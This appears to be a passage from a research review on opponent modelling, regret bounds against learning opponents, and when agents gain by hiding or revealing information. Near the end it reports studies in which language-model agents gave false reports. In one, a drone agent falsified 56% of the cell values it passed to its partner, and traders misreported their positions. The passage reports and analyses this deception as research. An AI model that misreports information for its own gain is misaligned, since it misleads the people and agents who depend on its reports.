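In *Learning to Model Opponent Learning (Student Abstract)*, Davies, Tian and Wang (2020) called it "unrealistic" to assume a fixed opponent, because agents have an incentive to keep learning. Their method, LeMOL, tries to predict how an opponent's policy will develop. One network summarises each episode, and another uses the sequence of summaries to update a representation of the opponent. The agent then predicts the opponent's next action from this representation and from what it has seen in the current episode.

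The LeMOL experiments used Keep-Away, where a defender tries to keep an attacker from a goal without knowing which of two landmarks is the goal. The attacker learned with MADDPG throughout. Over 15 runs, LeMOL predicted the attacker's actions more accurately and more steadily than a version that did not model the attacker's learning. Without access to the attacker's observations or policy, LeMOL performed about as well as MADDPG with centralised training.

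But LeMOL has to see the attacker's actions, and it needs records of several complete learning runs, from the attacker's first episodes until its policy settles. Developers can collect these records by restarting a simulated attacker, whereas a real opponent learns only once. The attacker also used the same learning algorithm throughout, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn to anticipate a familiar learning rule but does not test it against an unfamiliar one.

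Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, varied the opponent's behaviour more systematically. Their method, MBOM, works in four steps:

1. It fits a model to the opponent's recorded actions.
2. In a learned simulation of the environment, it searches for the actions that would serve the opponent best against the agent's current policy.
3. It retrains a copy of the opponent model on those actions, and can repeat the process to represent further rounds of reasoning.
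4. During play, it weights the models by how well each one predicts the opponent's latest actions.

The agent faced three types of opponent. Fixed opponents stopped learning before the test. Naive learners kept updating with PPO, a standard single-agent algorithm. Reasoning learners also predicted the agent's actions and kept refining those predictions. The table compares MBOM with PPO and with Meta-MAPG, a method that trains agents to adapt to learning opponents. There were two tasks: a small zero-sum game called the Triangle Game, where higher scores are better, and a football task in which the agent was the goalkeeper.

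| Task | Method | Fixed | Naive learner | Reasoning learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle Game (score) | PPO | −13.29 | −18.42 | −20.51 |
| | Meta-MAPG | −2.01 | −5.76 | −6.14 |
| | MBOM | −1.19 | −1.66 | −2.75 |
| Football (wins) | PPO | 40.6% | 21.5% | 25.8% |
| | Meta-MAPG | 44.4% | 36.6% | 31.1% |
| | MBOM | 59.5% | 51.3% | 64.2% |

PPO lost almost half its wins when the football opponents kept learning. Some of that drop may reflect stronger opponents, since a striker that keeps training should improve against any goalkeeper. The gaps between methods are more informative. MBOM led PPO by 19 percentage points against fixed opponents, 30 against naive learners and 38 against reasoning learners. Its lead over Meta-MAPG was about 15 points against both fixed opponents and naive learners, but 33 against reasoning learners.

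MBOM also uses privileged information. The agent sees the full state and the opponent's actions, and in games that are neither zero-sum nor fully cooperative, it needs the opponent's rewards while collecting data. The naive learners all used PPO, so the experiment varied how opponents learned much less than whether they learned at all.

More recent work has tested language models that keep notes on their opponents. *From Player to Master* (2026) trains a component called MemoPilot to update an agent's memory between games. In one experiment, the agent played five games against one opponent and then five against another, without clearing its memory. The table gives its scores against the second opponent.

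| Earlier experience | Rock-paper-scissors | Limit hold'em poker |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 0.43 | −1.36 |
| None, with memory | 3.28 | 2.03 |
| Five games against a different opponent | 2.56 | 3.26 |
| Five games against the same opponent | 5.22 | 3.58 |

The paper emphasises the poker result, where experience with the wrong opponent was almost as useful as experience with the right one. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent always did better with a memory than without one, but it scored lower when it started with notes on the wrong opponent than when its memory started empty. A likely explanation is that an agent learns something about poker from playing any opponent, whereas rock-paper-scissors offers little to learn except the opponent's habits. The experiment covers one abrupt change of opponent, which is easier to handle than an opponent that adapts to the agent throughout.

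### What fixed test opponents can show

There is a good case for testing against fixed opponents even if real ones change. When both sides learn, a rising score may mean that the agent has improved or that its opponent has got worse. A fixed opponent removes this ambiguity and lets research groups compare results. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) supplies a population of opponents in OpenSpiel, a free library of games, so that researchers can test every new method against the same ones.

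Agents may learn the quirks of the test opponents. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) limits this risk by replacing the opponent in stages. Candidate programs compete against one fixed opponent until they stop improving, and a stronger opponent built from earlier programs then replaces it. The search ranks candidates only within a stage, so their scores remain comparable.

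Tests against fixed opponents can support the claim that one method recognises or exploits a given set of opponents better than another. They can also refute the claim that an agent handles every opponent, since one failure is enough. They cannot show how long an advantage would last once opponents responded to it.

In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) explicitly exclude attackers that retrain against the deployed defender. They trained a program to defend a network of eight computers against two scripted attackers. One withdraws from a computer at the first sign of a decoy, and the other carries on if the target looks valuable. After three days of training, the defender's losses were about half those of two standard methods, and it did worse without its opponent model. These results support using an opponent model to tell the two attackers apart, which is useful if real intruders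 behave like one of them.

Testing only against fixed opponents can also hide the benefit of a better method. Yu and colleagues tested a version of MBOM that kept the model fitted to the opponent's past actions but dropped the simulated responses. It did about as well as the full method against fixed opponents, but worse against opponents that learned or reasoned.

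## What can be learned about a changing opponent from its actions alone

An agent usually sees what its opponent did but not the policy behind it, and that policy may change from one episode to the next. Learning theorists have proved lower bounds on how much reward an agent can lose as a result. These bounds apply to every algorithm, so they show which problems a better method could solve and which require more information or a more predictable opponent.

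### Regret in games with many steps

Suppose two agents play K episodes of H steps each. In episode k the agent follows policy μₖ and the opponent follows νₖ, and V(μ, ν) is the agent's expected return when μ meets ν. The agent's ordinary regret, also known as external regret, is

Regret(K) = max_μ Σₖ [V(μ, νₖ) − V(μₖ, νₖ)],

where the maximum covers a chosen set of benchmark policies. Low regret means regret that grows more slowly than K.

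In a one-step game such as rock-paper-scissors, standard algorithms keep regret to the order of √K against any opponent. Once the agent has seen the opponent's move, it knows what each of its own moves would have earned. In longer episodes it often cannot know this, because a different first action might have led to a state the agent never visited, and it has not seen how the opponent would act there.

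Liu, Wang and Jin, whose rock-paper-scissors example had a single policy switch, worked out the consequences for two-player games in which both players see the state. Their main benchmark is the best fixed Markov policy, which chooses each action using only the current state and step number. A history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened in the episode.

| What the agent sees | Opponent | Benchmark | Regret |
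|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent's policy, after each episode | Any | Best Markov policy | At most of order √K |
| The opponent's policy, after each episode | Uses only a few different policies | Best history-dependent policy | At most of order √K |
| The opponent's policy, after each episode | Draws from 2^H Markov policies | Best history-dependent policy | At least of order min(K, 2^H) |
| The opponent's actions | Keeps one history-dependent policy | Best Markov policy | At least of order min(K, 2^H) |
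| The opponent's actions | Draws from H Markov policies | Best Markov policy | At least of order min(K, 2^H)/H |

When the opponent reveals its policy, the agent can estimate how well policies it didn't play would have done. Liu, Wang and Jin's algorithm assigns a probability to every benchmark policy and draws one to play. After the episode, it uses the revealed policy and a learned model of the environment to estimate what every benchmark policy would have earned, then raises the probabilities of those that would have done well. The estimates include a bonus for rarely tried actions to encourage exploration.

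The set of benchmark policies can be very large, because the bound depends on the set's size only through its logarithm. With two actions, ten states and 20 steps, there are 2^200 deterministic Markov policies, but the natural logarithm of that number is only about 139. The harder requirement is that the opponent must disclose what it would have done in every state, including those that play never reached. A real rival would have little reason to do so.

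### Why seeing the actions is not enough

If the agent sees only actions, the opponent can make the game as hard as a problem with a hidden state. Liu, Wang and Jin prove this by having the opponent imitate such a problem:

1. The agent sees the current observation, which is the state of the game, and chooses an action.
2. The game moves to a state that records both the observation and the action.
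3. The opponent, which remembers the whole episode, calculates how likely each next observation would be in the hidden-state problem. It draws one at random and plays the action that stands for it.
4. That observation becomes the next state.

The agent's experience is then the same as in the hidden-state problem. Seeing the opponent's actions gives the agent no extra information, because each action is just the next observation. An algorithm with low regret against every such opponent would therefore solve every hidden-state problem of this type, and earlier work had proved that some of these problems take exponentially many episodes to solve.

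Suppose an opponent works like a combination lock. In each episode, the agent presses one of two buttons at each of 20 steps. The opponent makes the same move every time until the last step, when it gives the agent a reward of 1 if all 20 presses match a secret sequence that never changes. There are 2^20 possible sequences, or about a million, and each failure rules out only one, so the agent will need about 524,000 episodes on average to find the right one. The best Markov policy in hindsight would have earned the reward every time, so the agent's regret is also about 524,000. At one episode per second, trying every sequence would take 12 days with 20 steps and 34 years with 30. If the opponent revealed its policy, the agent could learn the sequence after one episode.

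This opponent's policy is fixed, so the difficulty comes not from change but from the number of possible histories, which doubles with every step.

An opponent that ignores history can be almost as hard to learn against if it varies its policy. In the last case in the table, the opponent draws one of H Markov policies at random for each episode, and the learner isn't told which. With 20 steps per episode (H = 20), min(K, 2^H)/H levels off at about 52,000 as K grows.

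Some of these bounds reflect a demanding benchmark more than a weakness in the agent. For example, an agent might earn 1 if its last action matches the opponent's last action, while the opponent flips a coin to choose each of its 20 actions. No agent can predict the last flip, so none can expect more than half the rewards, even if the opponent reveals its policy after every episode. But the benchmark is the best history-dependent policy in hindsight, which can memorise the last action that followed each sequence of 19 earlier actions. Over 1,000 episodes, only about one pair of episodes is likely to share the same first 19 actions, so the benchmark earns nearly 1,000 and the agent about 500.

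### The cost of computation

An opponent that reveals its policies gives the agent the information it lacked, but the learning problem can still be computationally hard. Liu, Wang and Jin proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee low regret in general, even if the agent knows how the environment works, the opponent chooses from a small, known set of Markov policies, and the opponent reveals its choice after each episode. The result holds unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in the class NP, which computer scientists consider very unlikely.

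The proof uses 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a set, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". In the game, the agent goes through the variables and chooses true or false for each. The opponent draws a clause at random and rewards the agent as soon as one of its choices satisfies that clause. Until then, the agent cannot tell which clause the opponent drew. The best fixed policy is the assignment that satisfies the most clauses, so an agent that quickly learned to do as well as this policy would also solve 3-SAT.

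### Settling for the equilibrium value

If the combination-lock game is zero-sum, the opponent could have held the agent to the equilibrium value of 0 by never giving a reward. An agent that never finds the sequence still gets this value. Its regret is large only because the opponent left a weakness that the agent did not discover, so the agent missed the chance to exploit it.

Agents can learn to earn about the equilibrium value without seeing the opponent's actions. For an opponent that changes often, the regret bound in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* grows like K^(2/3) over K episodes. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to order √K for any opponent that commits to a Markov policy in each episode.

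Earlier methods estimated the value of each state mainly from its history, so their estimates lag behind a changing opponent. If a state gives the agent a loss of 0 in each of 990,000 rounds and then a loss of 1 in each of the next 10,000, its average loss is still only 0.01. The new algorithm instead keeps many candidate tables of future losses and shifts weight away from those that the results contradict. This takes an impractical amount of memory, since even a two-step game with one starting state, four possible second states and 1,000 episodes requires about a trillion tables.

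Liu, Luo and colleagues say it is well established that an agent can achieve low ordinary regret when it can see the opponent's actions. Liu, Wang and Jin prove lower bounds that contradict this as a general claim. They say that earlier guarantees against adversarial opponents compare the agent's performance only with the equilibrium value.

In some games, an agent needs only the opponent's actions to reach this value. In *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*, Ablin and Cohen (2025) studied symmetric zero-sum games in which the agent does not see its rewards or know the rules by which states change. They proved that the agent can still force a draw in the long run by copying the opponent's actions in the appropriate states, even if the opponent knows the whole game.

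### Counting the opponent's reactions

Ordinary regret keeps the opponent's policies as they were and asks what the agent could have earned against them. But if the opponent reacts to the agent, different behaviour by the agent would have led to different policies. Policy regret takes these reactions into account. Let fₜ be the rule by which the opponent chooses its policy in episode t, given all the agent's policies so far. Over T episodes, policy regret is

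PR(T) = max_π Σₜ [V(π, fₜ(π, …, π)) − V(πₜ, fₜ(π₁, …, πₜ))].

The first term is what the agent would have earned by using π from the start, with the opponent reacting to π throughout.

The same behaviour can score well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, an agent that always defects in 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99. The benchmark policies here are constant actions.

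| Agent | Earns | Best constant action against the recorded moves | Ordinary regret | Best constant action if tit-for-tat reacts | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | Defect: 104 | 0 | Cooperate: 300 | 196 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | Defect: 500 | 200 | Cooperate: 300 | 0 |

No agent can keep both ordinary regret and policy regret low against tit-for-tat. Defecting always scores better against a recorded move, so each time the agent cooperates, it adds 1 or 2 to its ordinary regret. An agent with low ordinary regret must therefore defect nearly all the time, which earns it about 1 per round instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that such conflicts can occur with opponents that remember only a few rounds.

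They also found a common situation without this conflict. Many standard algorithms with low ordinary regret are "stable", meaning that a few different moves by the opponent would barely change what they do next. If both players use such algorithms, both also have low policy regret, at least when the benchmark is a switch to another action for a limited number of rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners end up defecting, and both have low policy regret because a few rounds of cooperation would not have led the other to cooperate. Low policy regret therefore does not guarantee a good outcome for either player.

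### Opponents that never forget

If an opponent can remember everything, an agent may be unable to avoid high policy regret. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives a simple example. The agent chooses left or right, and its partner chooses left, right or a safe action. The agent earns 2 if they match, 0 if they choose different sides and 1 if the partner plays safe. One possible partner plays left until the agent first plays right, and then plays safe forever. Another does the same with left and right swapped. The agent does not know which partner it has, and whichever side it chooses first would make one of them play safe forever. The best it can do is toss a coin and stick with the result, which earns 1.5 per round on average instead of the 2 it could earn if it knew its partner.

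A learning algorithm can fail even when the agent can always recover from past mistakes. Loftin and Oliehoek considered partners with whom the agent's long-run average payoff, if it commits to one action, depends only on that action. They proved that for any learning algorithm, there is such a partner with which it fails, because the partner can keep lengthening the time it takes to settle down. In a coordination game with ten actions and a maximum payoff of 1, the agent's average payoff can fall short of that of the best fixed action by nearly 0.32 per round.

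A partner that uses fictitious play also responds more slowly the longer the game has lasted. If an agent played left for 1,000 rounds and then tried right for only 500, it would conclude that playing right earns nothing.

### Restoring efficient learning

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, extended policy regret to games with many states and steps. Their opponent responds to the agent's policies themselves, including the current one, so it has more information than the agent does. They first proved that regret can grow in proportion to T if the opponent's memory is unlimited. They then added restrictions one at a time:

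- **Bounded memory.** The opponent responds only to the agent's last m policies. Learning can still take exponentially many episodes, because the response rule may change over time.
- **A stationary response rule.** The same m policies always produce the same response. The agent may still have to try every policy it has, because the opponent can respond to two nearly identical policies in completely different ways.
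- **Consistency.** If two sequences of the agent's policies prescribe the same behaviour in a given state and step, the opponent's response there is the same too.

With all three restrictions, policy regret grows only like √T. For example, an agent with two actions, four states and five steps has 2^20 deterministic policies, and without consistency it may have to test them all. With consistency and m = 1, it needs to learn at most 40 responses, one for each combination of state, step and action.

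When m is larger, the agent has to avoid changing policy too often. The algorithm plays each test policy for m − 1 episodes before collecting data, so that the opponent forgets the previous policies. Against tit-for-tat, this means repeating each action. From the second round on, cooperation earns 3 and defection earns 1, so the agent can learn that cooperation is better.

This version requires an upper bound on the opponent's memory. It also learns slowly if some situations are rare. The main term of its bound is 100 times larger if the rarest reachable situation occurs once in 10,000 episodes than if it occurs in every episode. Nguyen-Tang and Arora do not know whether this dependence is avoidable.

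An agent that minimizes policy regret still needs the opponent to be consistent, even if the opponent reveals its policy. The revealed policy is the opponent's response to what the agent actually did, but the agent needs to know how the opponent would have responded to each alternative. Liu, Wang and Jin's agent could use a revealed policy to evaluate all its alternatives because ordinary regret holds that policy fixed.

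Planning ahead can make a rational opponent inconsistent, although Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that self-interested opponents would tend to be consistent. Suppose a network's defender changes only how it guards the second computer on an intruder's route. An intruder that anticipates this may choose a different first computer, even though the defender's behaviour at the first step has not changed. The bound allows for approximate consistency, but then adds a term proportional to T, so the agent's average shortfall may never disappear.

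### Extensions since 2025

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2025) later relaxed some of these restrictions in *Policy-Regret Minimization in Markov Games with Function Approximation*. They obtained √T policy regret for a wide class of large games without treating every state separately. Their result requires a limit on how often new situations can surprise an agent that has learned from earlier ones.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) considers an agent that sees neither the full state nor the opponent's actions. The algorithm finds the models that fit its data and adopts the best policy under the most favourable one. It keeps that policy for a period whose maximum length doubles each time, but stops early if new results contradict the model. Policy regret again grows like √T, and Arora proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate.

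This result requires the opponent to respond smoothly instead of requiring consistency, so a small change in the agent's behaviour must cause only a proportionate change in the opponent's response. An opponent that always plays a best response violates this. In matching pennies, for example, its response switches completely from one side of the coin to the other when the agent goes from playing heads 49% of the time to 51%. The result also requires that a short window of the agent's observations reveal enough about the hidden state, and that the agent's set of possible models include the true one.

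Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, strengthened the benchmark for repeated games by allowing it to react to history and change gradually. They proved that low regret then requires both the benchmark and the opponent to have imperfect memory. Limiting memory to the last round is not always enough, because a player can store information in its own moves. For example, an opponent that cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round behaves like grim trigger. After the agent defects once, the opponent defects in every later round, because each of its defections causes the next. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues therefore require the influence of old events to fade exponentially.

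### How far the worst cases reach

A lower bound needs only one bad opponent for each algorithm, and that opponent may be contrived. The combination lock gives no reward or hint until the last step, whereas a footballer who gets past one defender can already see that the move was useful. The bounds also depend on the episode length H, and with five steps 2^H is only 32. Successful experiments with learning opponents, such as those with MBOM, are compatible with these theorems because the opponents used a few known learning rules. The theorems do rule out a general claim that an agent can learn to exploit any opponent by watching it play.

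The upper bounds can be equally remote from practice. In a game with ten states, 20 steps and two actions for each player, Liu, Wang and Jin's regret bound for revealed policies falls below the largest possible regret only after about 160,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent might learn much faster than this, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

Bounded memory is a questionable assumption for opponents that learn. Fictitious play gives every past round equal weight, and a neural network's parameters can reflect every game it has trained on. Arora's guarantee extends to opponents whose memory is unlimited but fades geometrically. That may include a learner that gradually overwrites old experience, but it does not include fictitious play.

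## When agents gain by hiding information, and when by revealing it

The lower bounds on learning from actions allow for opponents that follow any rule, including rules that do those opponents no good. An opponent that pursues its own reward also has to decide how much its actions should give away. Wong and colleagues said that some problems give agents an incentive to hide information, but they did not explain when. The argument has four premises:

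1. The agent knows something that its opponent does not, such as the cards in its hand.
2. The agent's best actions depend on this knowledge, so an opponent that watches them can work out what the agent knows.
3. The opponent's best response to what it has worked out lowers the agent's reward.
4. The interaction lasts long enough for that loss to exceed what the agent would give up by acting as if it did not know.

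If all four hold, the agent does better by hiding its knowledge at least some of the time, even though this means choosing worse actions. A poker player who bets only with strong hands soon finds that everyone folds, so she has to bet with some weak hands too.

Revealing information often does an agent no harm. A warehouse robot benefits when its movements show where it is going, because the other robots clear its path. An opponent whose policy ignores the agent's actions cannot exploit what they reveal. And in a single encounter, the opponent has no later round in which to use what it has learned.

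### A secret that loses its value when used

The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler devised a repeated game that meets all four premises. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) gives the game's two payoff tables, shown here side by side. The numbers are the agent's rewards, and the opponent loses whatever the agent wins.

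| | State 1, opponent plays left | State 1, opponent plays right | State 2, opponent plays left | State 2, opponent plays right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays top** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent plays bottom** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A fair coin flip determines the state before the first round, and the state never changes. Only the agent learns the state. Each player sees the other's actions, but the opponent does not see the payoffs, which could reveal the state.

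In State 1 the agent can earn something only by playing top, and in State 2 only by playing bottom. Suppose it always plays the row that can earn something. The opponent does not know the state in the first round, so the agent earns 1/2 on average. But the agent's first move reveals the state. From then on the opponent plays right in State 1 and left in State 2, and the agent earns nothing. Its average payoff per round falls towards 0 as the game continues.

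If the agent instead ignores what it knows and tosses a coin each round to choose between top and bottom, its actions carry no information about the state, and it earns 1/4 per round on average whatever the opponent does. Half the time it plays a row that cannot earn anything, but over ten rounds it still averages 2.5 in total, compared with 0.5 for using its knowledge openly.

Secrecy has no use in the last round, because no later rounds remain. An agent that knows the game will last ten rounds can choose its row by coin toss in the first nine and play the useful row in the tenth, for a total payoff of 2.75.

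Revealing a little information does not help in the long run either. Suppose the agent plays top with probability 3/4 in State 1 and 1/4 in State 2, but only in the first round. It then earns 3/8 in that round instead of 1/4. If the opponent sees top, it raises its probability for State 1 from 1/2 to 3/4; if it sees bottom, it lowers it to 1/4. In both cases, the most the agent can guarantee afterwards by hiding the rest is 3/16 per round, which is 1/16 less than before. Two such rounds cancel the first-round gain of 1/8, and the agent falls further behind in every round after that.

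### How much to reveal

Aumann and Maschler showed how much an informed agent should reveal in any two-player zero-sum game of this kind. Let p be the probability that the opponent assigns to State 1, and let u(p) be the value of a single round in which neither player knows the state. The agent can also guarantee u(p) per round by never using its information. In the game above, u(p) = p(1 − p), which is 1/4 when p = 1/2 and 0 when the opponent is certain of the state.

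The value of the infinitely repeated game is (cav u)(p), where cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. With two states,

(cav u)(p) = max [λu(p′) + (1 − λ)u(p″)], subject to λp′ + (1 − λ)p″ = p,

where the maximum covers all beliefs p′ and p″ and all λ between 0 and 1. In words, the agent can make an informative move at the start that shifts the opponent's belief to p′ with probability λ and to p″ otherwise, and then hide everything else. The constraint is there because a reasoning opponent's belief can rise or fall after a move but cannot shift on average. On a graph, cav u looks like a string stretched tightly over the top of u. Where u already curves downwards, as p(1 − p) does everywhere, the string lies on the graph and the agent should reveal nothing.

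Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues give two more of Aumann and Maschler's games, where the answer is different. In the second game, the rewards of 1 become penalties of −1. In the third, the rewards in State 1 are 1 at top-left and 2 at bottom-right, and those in State 2 are −2 and −1 in the same places. The table shows long-run average rewards per round when both states are equally likely at the start.

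| Game | Hide everything | Reveal everything | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards of 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4, by hiding everything |
| Penalties of −1 | −1/4 | 0 | 0, by revealing everything |
| Mixed payoffs | 0 | 0 | 1/6, by revealing State 1 half the time |

In the game with penalties, the agent can always play the row that contains no penalty. Doing so reveals the state to the opponent, but the opponent cannot use that information. The agent gains because acting on its knowledge is worth more than keeping it secret. The opponent's knowledge of the state can never itself help the agent, because the game is zero-sum.

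In the third game, the agent gains by revealing the state only some of the time. In State 1, it tosses a coin and reveals the state if the coin lands heads, and in State 2 it reveals nothing. When the agent reveals nothing, the opponent lowers its probability for State 1 from 1/2 to 1/3, and the agent can guarantee a payoff of 0. When the agent reveals State 1, it can guarantee 2/3. It does this a quarter of the time, so its average guaranteed payoff is 1/6.

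Later work has extended the theorem. *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) covers players who see only a signal of each other's actions. An agent then hides its information by choosing actions whose signals leave the opponent's beliefs unchanged, so it can use its knowledge freely if the opponent cannot see its useful actions. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) proves that the most the informed player can guarantee is still cav u for a broad class of payoffs that depend only on long-run play. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues' own results cover states that change over time, where what the opponent has learned goes out of date and the agent alternates between phases of hiding and revealing information.

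### What a record of play contains

These games differ in how much a player's actions reveal to a learner modelling it. In the first game, the informed player's actions look like coin tosses in both states, even after a million rounds. A learner could not tell from them which state applied, or even whether the player knew. An encoder like LIAM's, which reconstructs what another agent observed from how it behaves, could not recover the state either. In the game with penalties, a single move is enough to reveal it.

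A recorded trajectory therefore depends on what the agent stood to gain or lose by revealing information, so a learner cannot treat it as a neutral sample. More data does not correct this bias. A model fitted to the first nine rounds of the ten-round game would predict a coin toss in the tenth, when the agent starts to use what it knows. The informed player in that game causes this error only by withholding information, but an agent facing a learner may also plant false patterns over many rounds.

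The theorem assumes an opponent that draws every correct inference and exploits it. Against an opponent that keeps choosing left and right at random, an agent earns 1/2 per round by using its information openly and 1/4 by hiding it. How often real agents hide information therefore has to be measured.

### Withholding by language-model agents

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether a language-model agent would pass on information accurately when it could profit from not doing so. Two simulated drones explored a grid whose cells were worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round:

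1. A coordinator sent four target cells and their true values to the first drone, which could also see the whole map.
2. The first drone forwarded the targets to the second, with a value for each. The second drone had no other source of information.
3. The second drone chose a cell, and the first drone then chose from those that remained.

Both drones had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. Over eight runs of four rounds each, the first drone reported 128 values, of which 72 (56%) were false. The share of false reports per run ranged from 37.5% to 75%. The drone most often changed a 2 to a 1 or a 1 to a 2, making a good cell look ordinary or an ordinary one look good.

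In the run that Huang and colleagues print in full, the first round's targets were worth 0, 1, 2 and −1. The first drone reported them as 0, 2, 0 and −1. The second drone went to the cell worth 1, and the first took the cell worth 2. This happened in all four rounds, so the first drone finished with 8 points and the second with 4. Their total of 12 was the highest possible team score. With honest reports, the second drone would presumably have taken the best cell each time, reversing the scores. The false reports therefore conflicted with neither of the first drone's two goals, and only its partner lost points.

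This closely fits the argument for concealment, although the drone gave false values rather than just withholding true ones. It is weaker evidence about what agents do without such a motive, because all eight runs gave the drones a personal score to maximise and none tested agents rewarded only for the team's performance.

A second experiment by Huang and colleagues bears on premise 3, that an agent loses when its opponent knows its secrets. A supplier and a purchaser bargained over a price for up to ten rounds. In one setting, the supplier's cost was 40 and the purchaser would pay at most 120; in another, the figures were 70 and 150. The supplier's share of the available surplus was highest when it knew the purchaser's limit, urgency, and lack of alternatives. That share was 56% in the first setting and 68% in the second, which correspond to prices of about 85 and 124. But more information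 did not always help the supplier. When it knew about the urgency and lack of alternatives but not the limit, the two agents almost never reached a deal in the second setting. Each condition had only three runs, so the exact shares mean little.

Other agents have shared information much more readily. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, simulated a trading firm in which the model Llama-3.3-70B played every role. Two traders each received a private signal that was right 70% of the time and chose whether to share it. In one version, the rate at which traders withheld a signal that would have helped the firm was 1.7% without competitive pressure from the founder and 6.1% with it. In a second version, the rates were 3.3% and 4.1%, a difference that could easily be chance.

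The traders also reported their positions to a manager. In the first version, false reports could not affect their budgets, and 23 of 1,200 were false. In the second, the manager divided capital based on the reports, and only 4 of 1,200 were false. Zhang and colleagues do not establish that lying would have benefited the traders even in the second version. The drone's false reports had an immediate and obvious benefit, which may explain much of the difference between its 56% and the traders' less than 2%. The two experiments also differed in their instructions and tasks, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause.

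In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) looked for agents planning in advance to withhold information. Three language-model traders with private signals took turns in a market that paid 1 or 0 depending on the answer to a question. In some markets, they could also post public comments. In 99% of markets, the public comments were on average shorter than the agents' private notes, which Galanis calls information hoarding. Length is a loose measure of hoarding, because agents had to justify their trades in the private notes.

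The timing of the comments is more informative. As in the ten-round game above, a trader that planned ahead would keep its signal secret until its own last turn, when revealing it can no longer hurt the trader. The agents became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, but did so even in nine-round markets, where rounds 3 and 6 are not the end. The first two traders did not become more truthful at their own last turns. Telling the agents to maximise long-term profit made no difference. Galanis concludes that the agents partly understood the value of secrecy but could not plan with it in mind. The models in this part of the study came out in 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may plan better.

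Language models also reveal things they have reason to keep private. *Trilemma* (2026) examines agents that have to balance honesty, confidentiality and getting a task done. In 38 cases where open-weight models disclosed something sensitive, the models usually identified the risk correctly in their reasoning, then found reasons to dismiss it. Some described the disclosure as protecting the employee they worked for. Such agents' messages would contain secrets that a careful strategist would have left out, so the messages would not fit the theory either.

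### When silence looks bad

The strongest argument against expecting agents to hide information is an effect economists call unravelling. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that agents who can prove what they know may end up revealing all of it, because others draw conclusions from their silence.

Suppose a seller's product has a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can prove it at no cost. If the seller proves it, the buyer pays a price equal to the quality. Otherwise, she pays the average quality of the sellers she expects to stay silent.

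| Qualities still silent | Buyer's offer to a silent seller | Sellers that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | None |

Only the worst seller has no reason to disclose, so buyers can identify it by its silence. By the same reasoning, an agent that reliably cooperates would want to prove it, and opponents would become suspicious of any agent that refused to show its policy. Opponents would then offer access to their policies.

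A seller of quality 5 gains when the buyer knows its quality, so it discloses and starts the chain of disclosures. In Aumann and Maschler's first game, by contrast, the agent wants the opponent to believe the state is 2 when it is 1, and 1 when it is 2. The agent doesn't gain by proving the truth in either state, so no chain starts and the opponent learns nothing from silence.

Unravelling can also stop partway, for several known reasons listed in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023). If disclosure costs 0.6, the seller of quality 2 stays silent, because it would gain only 0.5 by disclosing. If half of all sellers have no way to prove their quality, a silent seller may simply lack proof. Buyers then offer silent sellers about 2.57, so sellers of quality 1 and 2 stay silent even when they have proof, because the offer exceeds their quality.

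Another reason is that one piece of evidence may reveal two things. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt from the study of war, country 1 demands a share of a territory from country 2, which may be strong or weak, and offers to leave it the rest. Suppose that fighting costs each side 0.1 of the territory's value, and that country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.4 if weak. A strong country 2 will accept no less than 0.7 of the territory, and a weak one no less than 0.3. If country 1 thinks there is a 1/4 chance that country 2 is strong, it earns 0.55 on average by offering 0.3 and only 0.3 by offering 0.7. It therefore offers 0.3, and country 2 goes to war if it is strong.

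A strong country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover the weak point in its defences. It would then receive an offer of 0.7, which is no better than fighting, and suffer a surprise attack. It therefore refuses inspections, and the two countries fight a war that wastes a total of 0.2.

*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses a broad class of games where the sender does not want the receiver to know everything. Typically, an employer who learns exactly what a worker would accept offers no more than that. In some equilibria of these games, the sender is worse off than if she had no evidence to show. Being able to prove something can therefore hurt an agent, because others may draw unfavourable conclusions when it stays silent.

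### Programs that read each other's code

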